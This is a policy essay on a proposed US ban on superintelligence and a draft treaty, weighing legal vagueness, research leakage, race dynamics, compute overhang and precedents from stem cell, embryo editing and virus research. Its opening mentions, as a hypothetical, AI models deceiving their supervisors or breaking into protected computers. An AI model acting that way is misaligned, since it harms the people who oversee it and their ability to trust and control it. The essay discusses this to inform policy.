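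The test for the ability to disempower humanity is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely run the full experiment. Officials would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a model can break into protected computers or deceive its supervisors, and then judge whether those abilities amount to the one named in the law.

Vagueness is a particular problem in a law that carries prison sentences. American courts strike down criminal statutes that do not give ordinary people fair notice of what is forbidden. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law because judges could not tell which crimes counted as violent. A defendant charged with building a superintelligence would argue that the ban was also too vague.

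Supporters can reply in part that the new department could publish tests for companies to check whether the general definition applies to their work, as regulators do for drugs and aircraft. The recklessness requirement would also protect people who had no warning. Both replies depend on the department doing its job before anyone faces trial, but the ban on superintelligence would apply even before the department issues its rules, while the pause would end only afterwards.

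Reason's objection that the bill would outlaw existing AI rests on the separate list of precursor traits, so changing "match or exceed" to "exceed" does not resolve it. In the release accompanying the bill, the sponsors still warn that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and Casar still promises an immediate halt to AI that develops new AI in place of humans. Together, these statements suggest that the halt would apply to models already in use.

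The sponsors may expect companies to remove such an ability and keep the rest of the model, since supervising removals is one of the department's duties. This would be difficult because models help with AI research largely by writing and testing computer programs, an ability millions of people pay for. Sanders and Casar could solve much of the problem by setting the threshold for research automation above what present models can do, or by regulating how companies use the ability.

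Other critics emphasise the benefits that a ban would prevent. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, called the proposal "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Sanders accepts that AI has value in science and healthcare, according to TechRadar, but thinks leading experts' warnings are serious enough to justify acting now.

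The loss to medicine would depend on which kind of AI it needs. Much scientific AI is trained with relatively little compute. By common estimates, DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with less than 10²² FLOP, which is below the thresholds in both the bill and the treaty. But EvolutionaryScale reported using slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3, a model for designing proteins that it announced in 2024. The bill's pause would not have affected ESM3, but the treaty would have prohibited it unless it received a special exception. Castro's objection is therefore strongest if the big medical advances will come from general-purpose models larger than today's. Nobody knows whether they will, and a supporter of the ban could reply that an irreversible catastrophe would be worse than a delayed cure.

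A ban also restricts freedom of inquiry. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty, requires governments to respect the freedom "indispensable for scientific research". The United Kingdom and China have ratified it, but the United States has only signed it. The covenant permits limits set by law for the general welfare, so a government could ban dangerous research but would have to justify the ban. In the United States, the constitutional protection of speech may matter more. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that this protection covers computer source code.

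Supporters can reply that governments already stop scientists from doing experiments that endanger other people, and that a training run using thousands of chips is more like an experiment than an essay. This argument works well for the Sanders–Casar pause but less well for the treaty, which could forbid researchers to develop an idea about efficient training even if their own experiments were small and harmless. The harm would come later, when someone else used the idea on a larger scale. Governments restrict some knowledge about nuclear weapons for that reason, but AI research is a far larger field, and most of it has been public.

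Some positions fall between the bill and the administration's voluntary approach. OpenAI has described raising the permitted level of intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar. This would let a company continue after meeting a safety standard, whereas the bill would never permit superintelligence, however good those techniques became. It would also leave open who decides when the techniques have improved enough, and if companies decide for themselves, the limit would be voluntary.

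### A small project under each text

Suppose three university researchers develop a training method that needs only a third of the usual computation to reach a given level of ability. They test it on a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so eight H100 chips could finish the run in about half a day.

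The Sanders–Casar pause would not apply, because the run is more than 80,000 times smaller than the threshold. The small model would not be a superintelligence and would be unlikely to have any of the precursor traits. The researchers might have more trouble if they used a commercial AI model to write their code, because that model might have the banned ability to speed up AI research even though their own model did not.

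Researchers' intentions might also matter, because the sponsors want to penalise anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules. An academic who wants cheaper models for hospitals would face little risk under that wording. A company that paid for the same research to train a frontier model just below 10²⁵ FLOP would face more, although prosecutors would have to prove its purpose and its lawyers would argue that it had complied with the threshold.

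The researchers would be within the draft treaty's limits on chips and training but could still break the law, because the treaty also restricts more efficient ways to train frontier models. If the technical body classed their project as controlled, they could continue under monitoring. If it classed the project as banned, they would have to stop, however few chips they used. They might argue that their method helps only small models, but they could not be sure of that without trying it on a large one.

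The 2025 statement would probably not prohibit the work of three people who designed a training method themselves, since they are not trying to build a superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement would have little reason to cover them either, but it might well cover an AI system that found the same method and used it to train its successor.

Of these texts, only the treaty would clearly restrict the project itself. The bill would apply only once someone used the method to build something large or dangerous. By then the researchers would probably have published the method, and laboratories in other countries could use it too.

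## When does displaced work do more harm than the work that was stopped?

A ban backfires if the work that reappears elsewhere is more dangerous in total than all the work it stopped. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. Even if she is right, a pause could still reduce the total danger, depending on how much research moves and how much more dangerous it becomes.

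### The break-even point

Suppose a ban stops R units of work, where a unit might be one researcher working for a year, and each unit carries one unit of danger. A share L of that work, the leakage rate, reappears elsewhere. Each displaced unit is k times as dangerous as a unit that stopped, so k is the hazard ratio. The ban removes R units of danger and the displaced work adds R × L × k, which gives:

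change in danger = RLk − R = R(Lk − 1)

A ban increases danger only if Lk is greater than 1. The size of the ban affects how much good or harm it does, but not whether it meets this condition.

As an illustration, if R is 100 and L is 0.2, 20 units of work reappear. If k is 3, the danger from those 20 units is 60, down from the original 100, and the ban has helped. If k is 6, the danger is 120 and the ban has made things worse. The break-even value of k is 1/L, which here is 5. With these numbers, evidence that secret laboratories are three times as dangerous as open ones would not be enough to show that the ban does harm.

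Scher informally estimates that an international agreement would leave only 1% to 10% of frontier research effort, which implies a much higher break-even point. To cancel the gain, each remaining unit of work would have to be 10 times as dangerous as before if 10% continued, and 100 times as dangerous if 1% continued.

The estimate is speculative, and Scher has no data from a comparable ban to support it. If enforcement were weak and 40% of the work continued, the break-even hazard ratio would be only 2.5.

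Research effort may also become harder to measure. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but few human experts, and it could run as many copies of the model as its chips allowed. Even if most of the world's AI researchers obeyed the ban, the amount of research might fall by a much smaller share.

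### What could make displaced work more dangerous

The hazard ratio may be high because careful people are more likely than reckless people to obey the law. In the earlier example, a ban reduces a field from 90 careful researchers and 10 reckless ones to 5 careful and 8 reckless. If a careful researcher poses 1 unit of danger and a reckless one poses 10, the average danger per researcher more than triples, from 1.9 to about 6.5. But total danger falls from 190 to 85, because only 13 of the 100 researchers remain.

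Selection of this kind alone cannot make a ban backfire. If some people leave a field and the rest carry on as before, total danger can only fall, unless those who left were making everyone else safer, as some may have been. Belrose argues that a pause would damage alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, by restricting researchers to testing their ideas on models like GPT-4 or weaker. If careful researchers prevent more harm than they cause, the formula leaves out some of the harm done by stopping them.

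The people who remain may also change how they work. A secret laboratory cannot invite outsiders to test its models, and its staff may hesitate to report an accident if doing so would expose them to prosecution. But it will probably have fewer chips and less money, so it may be unable to test its ideas at full scale, which could push k below 1.

Nobody seems to have measured k for AI research. There is better evidence about L, though it comes from other fields.

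### Carbon leakage

Economists have studied displacement in climate policy for decades. They call it carbon leakage when one country's limits on greenhouse gases raise emissions in other countries, for example because steel production moves abroad. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, defines the leakage rate as the rise in foreign emissions divided by the fall in domestic ones, so at a rate of 100%, global emissions stay the same.

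One study used changes in energy prices across 38 countries and 21 industries to estimate how emissions and trade respond when energy becomes more expensive in one country. The average leakage rate was 25%, meaning that cutting emissions by 100 tonnes at home added 25 tonnes abroad. Small economies that trade a lot had higher rates than large ones. The rate was about 44% for Luxembourg and about 7% for the United States.

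Carbon leakage rates already include the hazard ratio, because economists count tonnes of emissions rather than tonnes of steel. If a policy stops some domestic steel production and 10% of the lost output moves to foreign plants that emit twice as much per tonne, the carbon leakage rate is 20%. Carbon leakage rates therefore correspond to Lk, and a climate policy raises total emissions when its rate exceeds 100%.

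Other estimates vary widely. In a 2014 analysis of 310 estimates from 25 studies, Branger and Quirion found that leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Across 25 modelling studies, the mean was about 27%, but individual estimates ranged from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means that foreign emissions also fell, perhaps because cleaner technology spread.

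In at least one economic model, a climate policy raises total emissions. Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, found leakage rates as high as 130% when energy-intensive industries consisted of a few large firms whose costs fell as they grew. At that rate, emissions elsewhere rise by 1.3 tons for every ton cut. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a United Nations review of climate science, mentions this result but also cites studies suggesting that real-world conditions make it unlikely. Babiker's assumptions are harder to dismiss for AI, since a few companies with very high fixed costs do most of the frontier work.

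Evidence of what companies actually did is more mixed. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of international trade and found no significant leakage. But most trade research covers the early years of Europe's scheme, when governments shielded vulnerable industries with free permits. Four studies of investment did find significant leakage, as companies under European and Chinese schemes invested more elsewhere. Investment may be the better guide to research, because a company that finds it hard to move a laboratory can still open its next one abroad.

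Leakage also falls as a scheme covers more of the world. In the modelling studies, the estimated rate fell by nearly 5 percentage points for each additional tenth of global emissions covered. Chen and colleagues cite one model in which leakage through lost competitiveness drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's efforts. If AI research behaved similarly, a treaty that included both the United States and China would cause far less leakage than a ban in either country alone.

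A carbon price is much milder than a research ban because a company can pay it and keep operating. Researchers whose work becomes a crime have a stronger reason to move, so AI research could relocate at a higher rate than steel production.

### Crime displacement

Criminologists ask a similar question when police or shopkeepers make a crime harder to commit in one place. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to remove opportunities for crime. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the evaluations included 572 checks for displacement or its opposite. There were signs of displacement in 146 cases (26%) and of a "diffusion of benefits" in 152 (27%), meaning that the project also reduced crime it had not targeted, for instance in nearby streets.

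The 26% measures how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved, so it is not a leakage rate. A project that prevented 100 burglaries and pushed 5 into the next street would count the same as one that prevented 100 and pushed 95 there. The reviewers also counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends using the numbers only as a general guide.

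A subset of 13 studies is more informative about L because Guerette and Bowers could use it to compare the crime that moved with the crime that each project prevented. When crime moved to nearby areas, the increase was on average smaller than the reduction, so L was below 1. Another review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, examined 43 studies of larger areas and found that displacement was uncommon there too.

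These studies may miss some displacement, because offenders can move to places where researchers have no data or switch to crimes that victims rarely report. Studies of a ban on AI research would have the same problem, and a secret laboratory would try much harder to hide than most of these offenders do.

Whether crime moves also depends on the type of offender. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security, but career criminals may look for new targets or learn new methods. A leading AI researcher is closer to the career criminal in this respect, because he or she has spent years acquiring a rare skill that foreign employers want. But offenders usually stay near places they know, whereas an AI researcher who leaves the country must find an employer with many chips and a government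 willing to host the work.

Diffusion may also be less beneficial in research than in crime prevention. Crime can fall in neighbouring streets because offenders don't know how far the extra risk extends. Scientists who don't know how far a ban extends may abandon harmless projects, which would reduce the measured leakage rate without making anyone safer.

For a ban in one country, leakage of 5% to 30% seems a reasonable starting guess, although restricted medical research is a closer comparison than steel or burglary. The break-even hazard ratio would then be between about 3 and 20. This estimate treats the carbon rates as measures of L alone, which overstates L if foreign factories are dirtier than domestic ones. Leakage from a ban on work that a rival government badly wanted could easily fall outside this range.

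### When one success is enough

The formula R(Lk − 1) assumes that the total danger is the sum of the dangers from each source. This is roughly true of carbon dioxide, since a tonne does about the same damage wherever it comes from. It may be false for superintelligence, because a single successful project could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose five projects would each build a catastrophic system if nobody stopped them, after 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12 years. A ban that stops all but the slowest delays the catastrophe by eight years, while a ban that stops all but the fastest doesn't delay it. In the linear model the two bans look equally good because each removes 80% of the projects.

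Suppose a line of research would lead to catastrophe once any project completed it, and the leading project is four years from finishing while the second is six. A ban that stops only the leader delays the catastrophe by two years, the gap between the two projects. For American and Chinese companies, that gap may be only months. Displaced researchers could shorten the delay by joining the second project. If they helped it finish in five years instead of six, the ban would gain only one year. The ban would bring the catastrophe forward only if their help got the second project finished in less than four years. It could also do harm by handing the lead to a less careful team.

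A similar problem arises if each project has some chance of causing a catastrophe. With 100 independent projects and a 5% chance for each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If a ban leaves 10 projects, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so removing 90% of the projects removes only about 60% of the risk. If the remaining projects become three times as dangerous, with a 15% chance each, the total risk is about 80%. In the linear model, the same changes would cut the danger to 30% of its former level.

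A delay can be valuable if people use it to develop safety techniques or improve enforcement. But its length depends on the fastest project that continues, so a ban that stopped nearly all research could still achieve little if it missed one well-funded state programme.

### The race model

The number of projects can also affect how carefully each team works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI.

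Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than skipping precautions does.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

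Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut is worth εse/μ. But it also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time, so it costs ε/n. The gain equals the cost when:

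s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity both lead to less caution.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
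|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The model does not include a ban, but a ban that removed teams would correspond to moving from five teams to two, which reduces the risk in every column. If the ban also made the remaining teams more hostile, the risk could rise even if no work moved elsewhere. Going from five teams with an enmity of 0.5 to three teams with an enmity of 1 raises the risk in every column, for example from 60% to 67% in the first. This could happen if a ban removed two commercial rivals and left three hostile governments.

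Fewer teams are usually safer, but removing teams can slightly increase the danger when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

In the model with two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero when nobody knows any capability, 33% when each team knows its own and 42% when everyone knows everything. A ban that drives projects underground could therefore make teams more careful, because a team that cannot see a rival close behind has less reason to hurry. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also obstruct the trust teams need to reach an agreement. Real governments may also assume the worst about a hidden rival, as American politicians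 did in the late 1950s when they greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force.

In a discussion titled *AI arms race* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that teams would need to take some precautions just to produce a working system, which would limit how far they could cut safety. Another suggested adding a government regulator, which the model lacks. The model also counts a disaster next year the same as one in 30 years, so it leaves out the value of delay, the main benefit that supporters expect from a pause.

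### Does danger build up during a pause?

The overhang argument is that chips keep improving during a pause while companies cannot train larger models. When the pause ends, companies use all the improvements at once, and AI advances in a sudden jump that leaves researchers and governments little time to adjust. Belrose gives this risk as one of her reasons for opposing a pause.

The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. A commenter on a LessWrong essay about overhang imagined a three-year pause in which each year's new chips were four times as good as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 4³, or 64, times as much computation. That seems far too high for chips alone. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the computation a dollar buys doubled roughly every two and a half years, which gives a factor of about 2.3 over three years.

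Better algorithms could make up most of the difference. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, three years of research give another factor of 27, which multiplied by 2.3 is about 60. Overhang is therefore a much bigger concern for a pause like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, which limits large training runs, than for the draft treaty, which also restricts research on algorithms and chips. The estimate may still be too high for the bill's pause, since algorithmic research would probably slow if nobody could test ideas at full scale.

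Even a large overhang does not show that a pause does harm. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that a pause would be harmful from the weaker claim that it would help less than people expect. If companies catch up completely after a three-year pause, they only reach the point they would have reached anyway. For the pause to be harmful overall, the sudden jump in capabilities must be bad enough to outweigh three years of lower risk and any preparation made in that time.

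Companies might not catch up completely after a pause. *Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, compares two simple cases. Suppose AI normally advances one step a year and becomes dangerous four steps from now. If progress resumes at its old rate after a three-year pause, AI becomes dangerous in seven years. If companies instead catch up at once, they take three steps on the day the pause ends, and AI still becomes dangerous in four years. AI Impacts expects the result to fall somewhere between the two. A company learns from each large training run how to do the next, and it uses the revenue from one model to pay for its successor, so it would lose both advantages during a pause.

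In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by rapid catch-up, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend.

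Heninger suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields, and the workers are slow to return. A pause in AI would also reduce demand for AI chips, so chip-makers would have less reason to improve them. This last reason is weaker if companies are allowed to keep running their existing models, which also takes many chips.

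His search is useful evidence against treating overhang as the normal result of a pause, but few technologies depend on an input that improves as fast as computer chips. The land speed record, his closest match, is also one of the few cases where an outside interruption halted a technology while its main input kept improving.

Policy design also matters. AI Impacts points out that overhang causes trouble only if the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it. A gradually rising limit or a requirement that models pass safety tests would avoid a sudden end.

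Evasion is harder to deal with, and it may raise the hazard ratio during a long ban. Someone who breaks the ban in its tenth year can buy better chips for the same money than someone who broke it in the first, and can use any ideas that researchers have published since. A ban that starts with Lk well below 1 could therefore backfire later, unless enforcement improves as fast as the technology available to violators.

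## Did restricted medical research move abroad?

When a government restricts their work, medical researchers can emigrate, find another funder, hand the restricted step to a foreign partner or give up. AI researchers would have much the same choices. Scientists have done all of these since 2001, but embryonic stem cell research is the only field where anyone has measured the overall effect. The evidence from mitochondrial replacement, embryo editing and virus research concerns a few clinics, companies and grants.

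### Embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. They are controversial because scientists usually destroy an embryo to obtain them. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, and federal officials were preparing to fund research on them when George W. Bush took office.

Bush's rule of August 2001 allowed federal grants only for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), but it did not ban research on new ones. Scientists with such grants could still use private or state money to study new lines if they did that work in a separate laboratory. Many scientists wanted new lines because mouse cells had contaminated most of the old ones.

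Early evidence suggested that the United States was falling behind in research on human embryonic stem cells. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, found 132 papers from 1998 to 2004 that reported using or creating these cells. After 2002, American teams published significantly less than foreign ones. But their papers appeared in more influential journals on average, and American institutions kept entering the field. In 2004, 21 American and 29 foreign institutions published their first such paper.

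Science was growing quickly in many countries, so the gap might have opened without Bush's rule. To test this, *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared embryonic stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both in 1998, but Bush restricted only the stem cell research. For 16 key papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, the study counted the citing papers published each year in the United States and elsewhere. If American citations fell behind foreign ones for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

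By this measure, American output was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002–2003 and 29% below it in 2004–2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Bush's announcement came too late in 2001 to explain much of that year's shortfall, because research takes at least about six months to reach publication. Uncertainty after the 2000 election had probably discouraged scientists before he made his decision.

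These percentages compare American output with foreign output, so they can't show how much work moved. Suppose each side would have produced 100 papers without the rule. A relative fall of 59% could mean that Americans wrote 41 papers and foreigners still wrote 100, which is a leakage rate of zero. It could also mean that Americans wrote 51 and foreigners wrote about 124, which is a leakage rate of 50% because half of the lost papers were written abroad instead.

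Much of the recovery took place inside the United States. Furman and colleagues found that output at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other institutions recovered only partly. Rich universities could replace federal money more easily. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State governments also provided funding, though most of it arrived after the recovery had begun.

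Some scientists cut back their work in the field, and others moved abroad. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort because of the restrictions. In July 2001, a month before Bush settled the policy, Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell researcher in San Francisco, announced that he was moving to Cambridge, England.

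A later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), found no significant overall effect on American research. It counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same as their share of RNA interference papers and more than their 29% share of other stem-cell papers in the same years.

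Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Scientists published only 42 papers on embryonic stem cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so a total for the whole period mostly reflects the years after American research had begun to recover. The disagreement also comes from the choice of comparison. A 16-country study summarised in Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research* assigned each paper to the lead scientist's country. By that count, the United States produced 36% of embryonic stem-cell papers, close to the later figure, but 47% of RNA interference papers. The two studies therefore found similar American shares of stem-cell work but used different estimates of the share to expect.

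Vakili and colleagues also credited a paper to every country where one of its authors worked. Almost 30% of the American papers had foreign co-authors. If an American scientist had a partner in Israel do the restricted part of a project, the paper still counted as American. This method could therefore miss the kind of displacement that Bush's rule encouraged.

The same data include countries with much stricter laws. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as "constrained", most of which made research on embryonic stem cells illegal in some form. These countries produced only 11% of embryonic stem-cell papers, compared with 28% of other stem-cell papers and 25% of RNA interference papers, a far larger shortfall than the American one. The classification is open to argument, since the ten include Japan, which Furman and colleagues list as permissive. Without Japan, the constrained countries'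 share of embryonic stem-cell papers is about 7%, against 19% and 15% in the comparison fields, so the shortfall remains.

Countries where many people object to embryo research may have fewer scientists who want to do it, whatever the law. But the shortfall is consistent with Scher's view that most researchers obey a ban. The shortfall doesn't show that the missing work went elsewhere, because when some countries publish less, other countries' share rises even if they publish no more than before.

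There is some direct evidence of work moving abroad. Bush's rule most clearly discouraged the creation of new cell lines. According to research that Vakili and colleagues cite, American scientists did about 6% less of this work than their overall record in the field would suggest, while countries with flexible rules did almost 18% more in 2002–2005. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opening. American researchers also worked with scientists in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with those in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times as often in the other fields.

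But most of the early growth abroad was probably not displaced American work. In Owen-Smith and McCormick's sample, only 19 of the 132 papers involved cell lines ineligible for federal funding, so foreign teams were mostly studying cells that an American could have studied with a federal grant. *The race is on*, a study of papers from 2008 to 2010, found that American publication slowed and then declined in the final year while foreign output kept rising. President Obama had lifted the restriction in March 2009, so the foreign share was growing for other reasons as well.

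### Mitochondrial replacement in Mexico

Mitochondria produce a cell's energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Harmful mutations in this DNA can cause Leigh syndrome, a brain disease. It had killed two children of a Jordanian couple who came to John Zhang for help. Zhang's team took the nuclear DNA from one of the mother's eggs and put it into a donor's egg that had healthy mitochondria but no nuclear DNA. They then fertilised the egg with the father's sperm.

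American law blocks this treatment indirectly. A doctor who wants to try it on patients needs permission from the federal drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2015, Congress has used its annual spending laws to forbid the agency to spend its funds on accepting applications involving embryos with heritable genetic changes. Bush's stem-cell rule also restricted federal spending, but scientists could still look for other funders. A fertility doctor would have to leave the country to find another regulator.

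Zhang's team did nearly all the laboratory work in New York, although early reports gave the impression that the whole procedure had taken place in Mexico. Zhang told *New Scientist* that he had gone there because "there are no rules". According to a published reply excerpted in Epstein Becker Green's *Response First Birth Following Spindle Cell Transfer*, the team exchanged the DNA, fertilised the egg, tested the embryo and froze it in New York, then shipped it to Zhang's clinic in Mexico, where a doctor transferred it to the mother's womb. She gave birth in the United States in April 2016, so the transfer must have taken place in about the summer of 2015, before Congress passed the spending clause. The obstacle then was the older requirement to get the FDA's permission.

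Only one step of the treatment therefore moved abroad, and moving it did not make the rest legal. In an August letter to Zhang, the FDA (2017) said he had exported the embryo without meeting the conditions for any exemption. He had promised not to use the technique in the United States again without permission, but his companies were still advertising it, including as a treatment for age-related infertility. The agency asked him to explain how he would correct the violation. It imposed no penalty in the letter, so other doctors may see moving a step abroad as fairly safe.

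The claim that Mexico had no rules is also doubtful. *Mexico and Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques*, a review of the case, cites a Mexican regulation that allows research on assisted fertilisation only for sterility problems that doctors cannot solve another way. The mother could conceive and had already given birth, so two legal scholars concluded that the team had broken the regulation. Another scholar argued that her history did amount to sterility. In response to freedom-of-information requests, five Mexican health bodies said that nobody had consulted them. A federal commission said that it had been asked about the case but would not reveal its view.

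The regulation Zhang found in Mexico was unclear and unlikely to be enforced. His visit may have harmed Mexican patients. Six days before the news broke, a committee of the Mexican Congress had approved a bill that would heavily restrict assisted reproduction and ban embryo research. The bill stalled after protests, but the deputy who proposed it now said he also wanted to prohibit techniques involving three parents.

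Other cases of the technique's use abroad are better seen as work that would have happened there anyway (E₀ in the leakage formula) than as displacement. The Center for Genetics and Society's *3-Person IVF* lists reports from late 2016 of two pregnancies in Ukraine, where a local doctor was treating infertility, and of a birth in China. Nothing in those reports suggests that an American or British rule drove the work there.

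Zhang had also tried a related technique in China in 2003, on a patient with a different fertility problem, and no baby survived. He therefore accounts for two of the best-known attempts outside his home country. Only one birth is confirmed to have resulted from work moving out of the United States, and the 2015 clause cannot have caused that move.

### Editing embryos

He Jiankui's experiment is probably the best-known violation of a rule on medical research. In November 2018, the Shenzhen scientist announced that he had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, on embryos that became twin girls. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV. At the time, nobody could tell whether the editing had also caused harmful mutations that the girls might pass on to their children.

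Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited using edited embryos for reproduction, but they carried no specific criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China later created a specific offence for implanting edited embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

He Jiankui was a Chinese scientist who ran his experiment in China and hid it from the authorities there, although people sometimes cite him as an example of research moving to a country with weak rules. His case is evidence that a determined researcher can evade a rule at home, at least until he wants credit for the result. It is weak evidence about whether a ban in one country sends work to another.

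The American spending clause also covers edited embryos, so nobody can lawfully use them to start a pregnancy in the United States. The clause doesn't stop privately funded scientists from editing embryos in the laboratory. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a company that does its research openly in New York. It tests its editing tools on stem cells taken from embryos donated by families with inherited diseases. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes the results will persuade Congress to let the FDA consider trials.

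A ban on use can therefore keep research at home while discouraging the final step. How long the research stays will depend on whether companies expect the law to change. A company that spends years perfecting a treatment but fails to persuade Congress will be able to sell it only abroad.

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, an embryo-editing company in San Francisco, had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that Chase Denecke, the founder of Bootstrap Bio, expects that early customers might be couples who travel to countries with lenient rules on fertility treatment. NPR quotes Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, who fears "genome-editing tourism".

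The plans of Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive have attracted publicity, but none of the three companies has announced a pregnancy. By late October 2026 Bootstrap Bio had closed because it could not raise more money, and Manhattan Genomics, which Tie had co-founded, had dissolved after its founders disagreed about where to operate. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough. Preventive had raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, but said it would first establish whether editing was safe.

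Legal uncertainty seems to be part of the reason. According to 凤凰网, the other founder of Manhattan Genomics thinks it may discourage investors, and one investment firm stayed out on ethical grounds. Three scientific organisations proposed a ten-year moratorium in 2025. Scher predicted that investors would leave a field that had become a legal risk. This fits Bootstrap Bio reasonably well, though Preventive shows that a few rich backers may be enough to keep a small field going.

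Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, distrusts the companies' motives but believes nobody can stop them. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports a similar worry that a determined company could exploit the lack of international controls. They may be right, since one willing clinic would be enough. But governments can also block the work before anyone moves it to their country. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to implant edited embryos, but held back after the health ministry called clinical use premature.

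### The virus pause and Wuhan

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes a virus more infectious or more deadly, usually to learn how a pandemic might begin. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It also asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a system for reviewing such projects individually.

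The pause initially affected about 20 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later exempted around half. Nobody has done a study like Furman's on the pause. With so few projects, a comparison of American and foreign papers would probably be too imprecise to be of much use.

The claim that the pause moved work to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China became popular after the COVID-19 pandemic began in the same city. In April 2020, for example, Christina Lin argued in *Asia Times* that the United States had outsourced research on bat viruses to Wuhan after restricting it at home. The pause would be the most harmful case of displacement in history if she is right, the pandemic began in that laboratory, and the displaced work produced the virus.

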